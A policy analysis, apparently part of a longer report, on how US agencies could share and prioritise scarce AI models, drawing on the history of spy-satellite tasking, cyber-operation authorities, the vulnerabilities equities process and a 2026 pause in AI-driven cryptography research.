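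Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that agencies have lost their guidance on rights, and that Trump promised to respect civil liberties but gave agencies little idea how. EPIC also notes that he referred to the privacy of American "citizens", although the legal protections cover many noncitizens.

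Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the opposite trend, citing the memorandum's testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance as signs that the administration was becoming more careful. Both views can be right, because Klare compared the memorandum with Trump's own 2025 policies, while EPIC compared it with Biden's framework. The new rules are stricter than Trump's 2025 policies but much less specific than the Biden framework they replaced.

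Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, gave more mixed verdicts for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in separate assessments published as *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, liked the combination of fast purchasing, testing and contract terms, because the government depends on models it can't build itself. He thought the hardest question was still who decides which uses are lawful. It could be the supplier, the executive branch, a court or Congress. He wanted Congress to write the main rules into law.

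Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change. He welcomed the emphasis on human commanders' responsibility, which was also in Biden's memorandum, but doubted people would trust this White House to enforce that responsibility. He also asked what the country would gain by losing the technology of one of its leading AI companies.

These four critics and supporters wrote mainly about what agencies may do with AI, not about which agency should get a scarce model first. Their focus is understandable, since a badly chosen target or an illegal search does more visible harm than a long queue. But even if Congress adopted all their suggestions, the data centre's manager would still have no way to choose between the substations and the supply routes.

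### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's letters, websites and reports. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the definition, which covers whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. That may include an email filter, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Statutes and earlier presidential documents, including NSPM-11, keep the old term. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

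Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the order. Its chair is Jay Clayton, a former securities regulator and federal prosecutor who had become DNI on August 3. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles him and the three other leaders. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's technology chief and had led its negotiations with Anthropic. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also on the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

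Trump gave the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays The Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. The members will study the risks of AI, review how companies and agencies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under "existing authorities". They had 120 days to report on these matters and on what role the federal government should play. The Force appears only to coordinate and advise, since nothing in that account lets it give an agency an order, move its money or assign it computing time.

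The Force's influence could exceed its formal powers. It reports to the president and to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff who let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model. If Clayton recommends that one agency give up capacity to another and Wiles agrees, the agency will probably comply, whatever the charter permits. Halperin observed that officials' influence depends mostly on their relationship with the president, so a weaker chair might achieve nothing with the same charter.

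None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, OMB or the National Cyber Director's office. CISA and Commerce's testing unit therefore have no leader from their own departments on the Force, though they may take part in its work in other ways. Either Michael or Clayton could speak for the NSA, because it belongs to both Michael's department and Clayton's intelligence community, and they could disagree about what it needs.

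The choice of leaders makes more sense for a body that deals with the public. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Ferguson's agency handles complaints about products, and Kupor's can help the government hire engineers. Neither agency has much to do with deciding whose computing job runs next on a classified network.

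The Force's progress is unclear. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due on February 1, 2027. The Force was not among the bodies that issued the December statement on cryptography, though it may have helped behind the scenes.

Clayton argued for the Force by telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A single coordinator with access to the president could also prevent some of the confusion that arose in the spring, when technology chiefs didn't know whom to ask about Mythos. The DNI is a reasonable choice, since much of his job is getting agencies that guard their independence to work together. But he also represents agencies that want the same models as everyone else, so a civilian department that asks him for more time on a scarce system would be asking a competitor.

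## How agencies learned to share reconnaissance satellites

The public rules of 2026 give officials no way to decide whose job should run first on a crowded AI system. American officials have had to make such decisions about spy satellites since August 1960, when a CORONA satellite returned the first film of the Soviet Union from orbit. The CIA, the armed services and the military's mapmakers all wanted the pictures, and civilian agencies used them too, according to a history by the U.S. Geological Survey. The agencies had a procedure for choosing targets almost from the start, and they fought much harder over who would build and run the satellites than over targets.

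### The CIA against the Air Force

In 1958 President Eisenhower set up CORONA as a partnership, with the CIA in charge of the camera, contracts and secrecy, and the Air Force in charge of the rockets, launches and recovery. The Air Force was also developing another satellite, SAMOS, which officials elsewhere suspected it wanted largely for its own purposes. In September 1961 the Kennedy administration put these programmes and the spy planes under a secret new body, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). The two sides rewrote its terms three times in the next four years, as Richelson recounts in *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits* (2003).

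| Agreement | Who ran the NRO | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | A CIA official and an Air Force official, jointly | The CIA official left after five months |
| May 1962 | One director, answering to both the Secretary of Defense and the CIA's director | The CIA kept its own secret projects, so the director was responsible for work he didn't control |
| March 1963 | One director under the Secretary of Defense | The director tried to take CORONA from the CIA, which resisted |
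| August 1965 | One director under the Secretary of Defense, with a three-member committee guiding him | The quarrel eased, but the two sides still competed to build new satellites |

The first arrangement worked only while Richard Bissell of the CIA and Joseph Charyk, the under secretary of the Air Force, got along. Bissell's successor, Herbert Scoville, disputed most of the powers Charyk claimed. By late October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, the two men were no longer speaking.

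Charyk's successor, Brockway McMillan, had a good argument for putting CORONA under one manager. Four of the six satellite missions in the first five months of 1963 had failed, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that divided technical responsibility was holding the programme back. But McMillan chose an Air Force general for the job. CIA officials thought that the people who used the pictures should help run the cameras, and complained that the Air Force's staff cared more about launch dates than about what the film showed. When an NRO officer told the CIA in early 1965 that the year's 16 planned CORONA launches would go ahead on schedule, the CIA's representative replied that missions should follow intelligence needs.

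General Lew Allen, who served in the NRO and later ran the NSA, thought the Air Force's engineers were better at finishing on time and within budget, and the CIA's were better at coming up with new ideas.

Perry's internal history of the NRO, *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965*, calls the period after 1963 "Years of Acrimony". John McCone, the CIA's director, threatened to liquidate the NRO if the Air Force absorbed CORONA. Albert Wheelon, who had replaced Scoville, wanted a satellite for intercepting signals but didn't trust the NRO to give the idea a fair hearing. Because the CIA had its own budget, he could bypass the NRO and start the project with CIA money. The NRO's comptroller never managed to find out how much the CIA was spending.

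The August 1965 settlement gave the Pentagon the final say in disputes, and in return the CIA got a permanent seat on the committee and guaranteed work. Under the NRO's *Agreement for Reorganization of the National Reconnaissance Program* (1965), the committee consisted of the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the CIA's director and the president's science adviser. The NRO's director attended without a vote. If the three members couldn't agree, the Secretary of Defense joined them and decided. The CIA would improve CORONA's cameras and build the camera for the next wide-area search satellite, while the Air Force got the high-resolution cameras and most of the spacecraft and rockets.

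McMillan, whom the Pentagon had already fired, later called the agreement "a victory for the wrong guy". Wheelon thought it gave the NRO's director "adult supervision". The rivalry continued, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Higher Management of Pine Gap* describes struggles between the CIA and the NRO over signals satellites into the mid-1990s.

Throughout these fights, the United States Intelligence Board, a group of agency representatives under the CIA's director, kept the power to decide what the satellites should photograph and how often. A centre in the NRO turned the board's priorities into a plan for each orbit. In April 1965 McCone proposed moving the centre to the CIA, and McMillan warned that the Pentagon would then struggle to get its requests recognised. The final agreement left the centre in the NRO but required both sides to staff it, because neither trusted the other to interpret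 the priorities, even those that both had helped to write.

### How a target reached the camera

The board did most of its detailed work through the Committee on Overhead Reconnaissance (COMOR), which the CIA's director set up in August 1960. Papers that the CIA (1995) declassified cover COMOR's first weeks. Each agency on the board sent a representative to the committee, and the director picked its chairman with the board's agreement. The Committee on Imagery Requirements and Exploitation (COMIREX) replaced COMOR in 1967.

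Agencies began by submitting requirements, which listed the places they wanted photographed and why. On August 18, 1960, the day of the first successful launch, an officer of the Joint Chiefs sent COMOR "urgent requirements" for both CORONA and ARGON. ARGON was a mapping satellite that used the same rockets and launch pads as CORONA, so the military's need for accurate maps competed with the search for new missile sites.

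The committee then sorted the requests. That day its chairman, James Reber, issued a list of 32 highest-priority Soviet targets, originally intended for the U-2 spy plane. Finding long-range missiles outranked everything else. Many of the targets were stretches of railway, because analysts expected to find the missiles near certain lines. Reber did not rank the 32 targets against one another; the committee would do that when necessary.

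Within a month, on September 13, the members looked at a map of the targets with an overlay of what the first mission had probably covered. They chose one main target for planning the next orbit and named a substitute in case film that was about to arrive already showed the first choice. This was sensible, since a second picture of the same railway is usually worth less than a first picture of another one.

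Later planners also specified how often targets should be photographed. NRO's *Development of Target Model for the DORIAN System*, a study for the camera of a crewed spy station, counts 168 aiming points for long-range missile deployment and 71 for shorter-range missiles, and gives the required frequency for each category.

To fit these demands to each flight, the NRO's staff chose among possible target programmes and approved the one the satellite would carry. A satellite could photograph only what lay beneath its path, and the mission ended when the film ran out. Flying lower gave more detail but made the orbit decay faster, so later satellites carried small rockets to push them back up.

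After an aircraft caught the falling film capsule, the agencies still had to wait their turn for copies of the film. In September 1960 COMOR ranked the CIA's photographic centre first, so that several agencies could interpret the pictures jointly. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, was in the next group. COMOR also told the laboratory to put quality ahead of speed, because interpreters had to enlarge the pictures to see anything useful.

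The agencies argued about procedure as well as targets. In 1962 the Pentagon's intelligence agency sent COMOR a draft, *Requirements and Requirements Procedure for Satellite Photographic Reconnaissance*, to replace the committee's own. The committee also had to revisit old decisions. The CIA's *Committee on Imagery Requirements and Exploitation* (1974) lists reviews of Cuba and the Middle East as business for a single meeting.

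A request in the summer of 1970 strained the procedure. Egypt and Israel agreed to a cease-fire along the Suez Canal in early August. The intelligence agencies needed photographs of the area from near the start of the cease-fire, since without them nobody could later prove that one side had moved its weapons forward. A CORONA satellite had been in orbit since July. Its operators changed the orbit to cover the Middle East and extended the mission to 19 days, though the satellite had no solar panels for recharging. It photographed the area on August 10, and the pictures became the baseline for checking compliance.

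The NRO's director congratulated the team, according to the CIA's history of the programme. The change of orbit probably meant that some other agency lost a picture, because CORONA was mainly meant to photograph the Soviet Union and China. Still, an urgent request could displace a planned one within days, even on a satellite that nobody could refuel or reload.

### Turning the president's priorities into numbers

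COMOR ranked targets for cameras. NSA's *NIPF* (2003) reports that in February 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a system for ranking subjects across all forms of intelligence. Its core is a matrix with intelligence subjects on one side and countries or organisations on the other. According to NSA's *Reminder* (2003), each combination gets a priority from 1 to 5. For example, a hostile country's nuclear weapons might get a 1 and its crop failures a 4. ODNI's *ICD 204* (2007), a directive from the DNI, required an update twice a year, with changes in between when events demanded them.

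ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a newer version from January 2021, explains who sets the numbers. The president and the national security adviser choose the top tier. Cabinet departments and intelligence agencies say what they need, and a senior expert on each subject weighs their proposals and recommends priorities. Only the DNI can change a priority. Agencies must label their collection requirements with common codes so officials can later check whether the effort matched the ranking.

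The numbers also affect budgets. FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence. But the framework ranks subjects, and satellite operators need instructions about particular places. They can't tell from the rankings alone whether to photograph a priority-1 missile base for the third time this week or a priority-3 port that nobody has seen for a year. Someone closer to the satellite's operation still has to judge what the next picture would add.

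The DNI settles conflicts over the use of national collection systems unless the president directs otherwise or the Secretary of Defense takes over tasking under plans agreed in advance with the DNI. The secretary and the DNI can therefore decide before a war who will control the satellites during it. The agencies that wanted Mythos in April 2026 had no publicly known plan of this kind.

### Requests that grow

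An agency that asks for a satellite picture usually doesn't pay for it, so it has little reason to ask for less. In May 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that the Strategic Air Command wanted complete photographs of the Soviet Union every week, and in some cases every day. He estimated that meeting every requirement proposed for SAMOS would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a year and called the situation "simply absurd", according to Richelson.

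CORONA's early results show that weekly coverage of the Soviet Union was far out of reach. The first successful mission photographed about a million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union alone covered more than eight million, so weekly coverage would have taken at least eight such missions a week. The programme managed only 12 productive missions from 1960 to 1962.

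Agencies can also inflate requests in subtler ways. An agency that asks for weekly pictures of a site when monthly ones would do uses about four times as much film. An agency can also tie its request to whatever subject ranks highest. In his 1960 list, Reber attributed the growing interest in Soviet bomber bases to the possibility that some of them were linked to missiles. That may well have been sound analysis, but an agency that only wanted pictures of bombers would have had good reason to make the same argument.

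Officials have some defences against inflated priorities. On a committee, each agency sees what the others ask for and can object. Under the 2021 directive, the subject experts judge competing claims, and senior officials must propose subjects to "de-emphasize". This matters because a ranking is useless once everything is a 1. However, the agencies nominate many of the experts, who may find it awkward to tell their employers that a request can wait.

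### The Gulf War and late pictures

Satellites that used film were too slow to help in a crisis. Wheelon learned from the Cuban missile crisis "how irrelevant satellite systems were to current intelligence and crisis management", as The Space Review quotes him. He had the CIA start work on a satellite that could transmit its pictures almost immediately, and the first one flew in 1976.

Commanders in the 1991 Gulf War still got their images late. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition's forces, complained to senators that June that the intelligence system couldn't give a commander up-to-date images when he asked for them. Much of the delay occurred on the ground, so a commander could get a satellite pointed where he wanted and still attack using an old photograph. There were too few people to interpret the images, and the armed services had brought equipment that often couldn't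 exchange pictures with another service's.

The government responded mostly by merging offices. In 1992 the Central Imagery Office took over COMIREX's work. Four years later the National Imagery and Mapping Agency absorbed it, along with the Defense Mapping Agency and other units. The merger made one agency responsible for more of the steps between a request and a finished picture, but it didn't add interpreters. *IC21*, a House study from 1996, predicted that interpretation would be the "chokepoint" as images multiplied. After the merger, the Congressional Research Service's *Imagery Intelligence* still found broad agreement that the agencies needed to choose targets better and to process and deliver pictures faster. CISA, with its reduced staff, could face the same bottleneck when checking the flaws that an AI model finds.

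### Using the satellite rules for an AI model

The most useful lesson is that the organisation running a shared system should not set its priorities alone. The NSA could run a shared model on a classified network while a committee that included CISA, the Treasury and the Energy Department ranked the jobs. The 1965 fight over the operations centre suggests that those departments would also want their own staff working beside the operators. It would also help to check new requests against past work, as COMOR did with earlier film, since two agencies might otherwise spend days searching the same software.

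A satellite over Siberia can't photograph Cuba, so even two requests can force a choice, but an AI model can work for the NSA and the Treasury at the same time. Nobody has to rank requests until the compute runs out. At that point the operators can divide the capacity or pause a job within seconds, so fixed shares are as practical as a ranked queue. A committee could write the rules in advance and leave the operators to apply them.

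The amount of computing an AI request will use is also harder to predict. The NRO's planners could estimate how much film they would need to photograph a railway line, but nobody knows beforehand how much computing a model will need to find a flaw in a router, or whether one exists. An agency could use far more than its share without having exaggerated anything, so an operator would need limits on running time as well as a list of priorities.

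Agencies also have less reason to join a shared system for AI than they had for satellites. Few departments could afford a spy satellite, so most had to go through the committee to get pictures. But agencies can buy ordinary AI models separately, as the Pentagon and the civilian departments did in 2026. A common ranking would be easiest to impose on AI resources they can't buy separately, such as a restricted model like Mythos or the newest chips in classified data centres.

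The biggest difference between a satellite and an AI model is that the model can act. A satellite doesn't affect a foreign server, but an AI agent trying to get into one might crash it or alert its owner. Officials in the 1960s judged a mission's value separately from its risks. The 1965 agreement let the Intelligence Board set targets and priorities for flights over hostile territory, but the flights also needed operational approval from the 303 Committee, a White House group that reviewed secret operations. A high priority meant that a picture was worth having, but it didn't authorize anyone to send a pilot over Russia to get it. A shared AI system would need a similar second approval before any job that touched someone else's network, whatever the job's priority.

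## Cyber operations and secret software flaws

American agencies disagreed about how to handle foreign servers long before AI models could break into them. In 2008, the US military wanted to destroy a website that the CIA was using to catch terrorists.

### The forum that the CIA helped to run

Ellen Nakashima described the case in The Washington Post in March 2010, relying mainly on former officials who spoke anonymously. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up an online forum for extremists to watch who used it and what they planned. Saudi agents arrested some of the users before they could attack. But dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq every month, and American commanders came to believe that extremists were also using the forum to pass on plans against US troops. General Ray Odierno, a senior commander in Iraq, asked for the forum to be taken down.

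A task force from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Council debated the request, with NSA officials attending. The CIA said that taking down the forum would deprive the government of valuable intelligence. The NSA replied that removing it was a legitimate way to protect soldiers. The members also argued over whether the operation would be a covert action or a traditional military activity. The commanders prevailed, and military specialists took the forum down over the CIA's objections.

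They also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, according to the Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*. Several Saudi princes were furious, although the Americans had warned some Saudi officials. A counterterrorism official told Nakashima that the extremists moved to other sites, as the CIA had expected.

Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, a post on a specialist blog, called the lack of coordination between the agencies "appalling". That seems unfair, because the agencies had discussed the operation at length and knew that it would ruin the CIA's work, but they had no agreed way to weigh lost intelligence against a risk to soldiers. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA officer, thought the result was predictable. He said in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military would always expose a secret operation if American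 lives could be at risk. Outsiders can't judge whether the commanders were right, because both the lost intelligence and the evidence of planned attacks are secret.

### From committee review to delegated authority

President Obama tried to make such decisions more orderly with Presidential Policy Directive 20, which he signed in October 2012. The Guardian published the secret text the following June, after Edward Snowden leaked it. The directive distinguished between quietly collecting data from a computer and causing "cyber effects", such as disrupting or damaging the computer. The president had to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, which included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy.

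Officials who proposed an operation had to consider what intelligence the government would gain or lose, how the target might retaliate and what could happen to other people's networks. A working group from several agencies reviewed the proposals, and officials could take disputes up through the National Security Council. The directive therefore covered most of what had gone wrong in 2008.

Disagreements between agencies could delay operations. In 2016 Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in cyberspace, planned to remove Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, including Germany. Officials argued for weeks over whether to warn the countries first. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department wanted to warn them because they feared losing the cooperation of friendly governments. Military officials worried that a warning would leak. An agency could slow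 the operation without persuading anyone to cancel it.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The government has not published the full text, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate well-defined powers to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. The secretary can pass some of this authority to commanders. Other agencies can still comment, but they have much less power to delay an operation within the agreed limits. Timely approval matters for operations like one later in 2018, when, on the day of the US congressional elections, Cyber Command blocked the internet access of a Russian company that spread political disinformation.

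The State Department later wanted more say over operations that touched computers in other countries. CyberScoop reported in 2022 that President Biden's officials had reviewed the memorandum and planned to keep most of the military's authority. The review suggests that the agencies had moved from arguing about individual operations to arguing about the limits of the delegation. It is better to argue about limits in advance, when nobody is waiting for a decision, but the agencies then have to predict which operations will cause trouble, and probably nobody in 2008 would have predicted a problem with servers in Texas.

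### One officer for spying and attack

The NSA's director has also led Cyber Command since it began work in 2010, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". The director already led the military's network warfare unit in 2008, which may be why Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* said the NSA shut down the Saudi forum. Trump chose General Joshua Rudd for both jobs.

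The main argument for the dual hat is speed. If NSA analysts are reading messages on a server that Cyber Command wants to disable, one person who understands both jobs can decide the same day. The command also developed on the NSA's campus and relied on its staff, networks and tools. Two separate leaders would have to bargain over all of these. In 2022, a study group led by General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended keeping the arrangement.

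Opponents of the dual hat say the two jobs together are too big for one person, and a leader who settles the conflict privately can neglect one side. A separate NSA director who thought an attack would waste years of spying could appeal to the Secretary of Defense or the president, but under the dual hat that director would be objecting to their own decision. A review group that Obama appointed in 2013 recommended splitting the posts and letting a civilian run the NSA. Obama kept them together, but by 2016 his defense secretary and intelligence director both favoured a split. Congress then barred the Pentagon from separating the posts until its leaders certify that a split would not pose an unacceptable risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness.

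If Cyber Command wants Mythos to prepare an attack while the NSA is using it for defence and spying, this officer can decide in an afternoon how to divide the model's time among the three jobs. But neither organisation is responsible for hospitals or local utilities, so CISA would still need another way to get its jobs considered.

### How agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations around the world. The attackers used a stolen NSA tool that relied on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed the fix by May.

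Six months after the attack, the White House published the rules for deciding whether to use such a flaw or have it fixed. A secret version had existed since 2010. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) says that agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Any agency that learns of a new flaw not publicly known must submit it to the process, unless an exception applies.

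| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that learned of the flaw recommends disclosing or withholding it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Each agency agrees, or says it has a stake and objects | Five business days |
| Talks | The agencies that disagree look for a compromise | Seven business days |
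| Decision | The Equities Review Board seeks consensus, and votes if it can't reach one | Monthly meetings, or sooner if urgent |
| Appeal | An agency with a stake in the flaw takes the dispute to the National Security Council | Depends on the council |
| Disclosure | Usually the submitting agency tells the manufacturer | Seven business days where possible |
| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it has withheld | Once a year |

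The board has members from OMB, the DNI's office, the CIA and seven departments: Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The agencies that most often want to use flaws therefore hold a minority of the seats, although the NSA has extra influence because it runs the secretariat. An official at the National Security Council directs the process.

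The members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. They also consider whether the manufacturer can repair it and whether users will install the repair. They weigh these factors against how useful the flaw is for reaching important targets, including those in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, and whether the agencies have another way to reach them. They must also consider relations with companies and foreign governments. The charter gives these factors no numerical weights, so officials who agree on every fact could still vote differently.

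The board also has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can advise people on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, or secretly warn allied governments.

Some flaws never reach the board. Government researchers and incident teams don't have to submit a flaw they intend to disclose quickly, so most of CISA's discoveries probably bypass the process. An agreement with a foreign government or a company can restrict what an agency may disclose, and a classified annex contains further exceptions. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid a contractor to open a dead attacker's iPhone. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. A contract with an AI supplier could create a similar gap if it restricted what an agency could do with the model's findings.

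### Thousands of flaws and a monthly meeting

The government publishes very little about the results of these reviews. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how many there were or how serious the undisclosed ones were. An agency that disclosed nine minor flaws and kept one that could be used to break into half the world's phones would have a disclosure rate of 90%. According to the first official yearly count, from the DNI's office, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had first considered ten of these in earlier years, so it had evidently withheld some flaws and later decided to disclose them.

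Those 39 flaws can't be compared directly with the 129,000 that Glasswing members reported between April and July 2026, because most of the 129,000 belonged to organisations that wanted to repair them, and the board had no reason to discuss those. If agencies with similar models had found 1% as many flaws and wanted to withhold them, the board would have had 1,290 cases in four months, or about 320 at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes per case, each meeting would have lasted more than 53 hours.

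The members could delegate the easy cases, but a decision to withhold a flaw also goes out of date faster when many people have capable models. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND study of about 200 tools for exploiting unknown flaws, estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, about 83% of the flaws the NSA withheld would still be secret after three years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, only 12.5% would still be secret after three years, and outsiders would have found half by the board's first annual review. The 50% is illustrative, but several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests in June, which suggests that the 6% estimate is now much too low.

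A board that reviews flaws one at a time also misses how they combine. Two minor flaws that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, yet different agencies might submit them months apart. Disclosure has less immediate value when manufacturers are already struggling to repair known flaws, so the board would need to know where each new report would fall in the manufacturer's queue. A description of the flaw doesn't include that information.

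A board with this caseload would have to set rules in advance for groups of flaws. It might require immediate disclosure of any flaw in hospital equipment, and let agencies keep certain others secret for 60 days, after which disclosure would be automatic. The members could then spend their meetings on requests for exceptions. Under such rules, the board would sometimes disclose a flaw that it would have kept secret after a careful review, but when a board can't finish its agenda, flaws stay unpatched while they wait for a decision.

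### Treasury's clearinghouse

Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that people want repaired. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

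The clearinghouse should "deconflict" searches for flaws so that, for example, a bank and a cloud company don't both spend a week scanning the same program. It should also confirm that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs matter most. These duties come closer to tasking a shared AI system than anything in the public text of NSPM-11, although companies don't have to search where the clearinghouse suggests.

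Treasury is an odd choice to lead this work. CISA already coordinates repairs with manufacturers, publishes a list of flaws that attackers are using, and can order civilian agencies to install patches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a similar centre under the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, with help from Commerce's testing unit and the National Cyber Director's office. Treasury's experience is mostly with banks and has little to do with, for example, a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps. The clearinghouse may rank financial software too high because its staff understand it best.

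Choosing Treasury has some advantages, though. Bessent had taken an early interest in Mythos, banks have the money and engineers to help, and CISA was short of staff. Treasury also has no hacking units that would want a flaw left unrepaired, so companies may trust it more than they trust the NSA. But Treasury will have to borrow most of its technical knowledge from CISA and the NSA, and companies' trust will then depend on what those agencies can see, because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to the NSA's hackers.

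The order left much of this unsettled. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asked who would govern the clearinghouse, which agencies and companies would take part, and what each would have to do. It also noted the order's emphasis on small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A better list of flaws helps these organisations least, because they often have nobody to install the fixes.

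### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company can fix a faulty program with an update, but everyone who uses a weak encryption method has to replace it, which can take years.

The companies had been open about earlier discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported weaknesses in a proposed digital signature scheme and a shortened version of a common cipher. No system in use was at risk. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI's new ability to find such weaknesses had arrived at the best possible time, because the world was already choosing new encryption methods and could test them before relying on them.

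VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing unit about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA wanted the two companies to limit such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The same report quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it "new" and "valid".

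Accounts differ on how fully the companies complied. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), citing a December 6 Reuters report, says all three had paused. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

The public learned of the problem on December 2, when the National Cyber Director's office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA issued their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged companies to upgrade quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers. Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the government's call the next day, according to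 ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised new safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks. They also brought forward their own systems' upgrade by several years, to the first half of 2027. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

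The government's public warning resembles one of the middle options in the 2017 charter, which is to tell people how to protect themselves while keeping the weakness secret. The charter applies whenever the government learns of an unknown flaw, so the companies' reports may have gone to the Equities Review Board. If a weakness affects NSA-approved cryptography, the charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting it, so the agency would both present the case and run the secretariat.

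The NSA has strong reasons to want both secrecy and a fast upgrade. It protects classified networks, and intelligence officials told VandeHei that China might steal the companies' work. It also breaks codes, and a weakness that only it and a few companies understand could help it read foreign messages, including old ones it has stored. Nobody has shown that this motive influenced the request. The NSA is hurrying everyone towards new encryption, which shortens the time it could use the weakness and suggests that defence was its priority.

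The companies benefit from appearing responsible, and they want to keep testing their models' abilities without waiting for an agency's permission. Other users need to know how urgent the danger is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks". He could not tell whether the companies were hiding an attack that would work against Ethereum. Similarly, a hospital with a limited budget must decide whether to replace its encryption this year or next without knowing which parts are weakest.

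The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to The Block. These might require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit what the companies' commercial models can do, and let the NSA see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become binding or which agency would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that they would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

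He is probably right about the long run, but a temporary pause could still help. Six months would cover most of the time that Anthropic and OpenAI say they need to upgrade their own systems. It would do much less for a utility that needs five years, and the case for secrecy weakens each month because a foreign laboratory might find the same thing.

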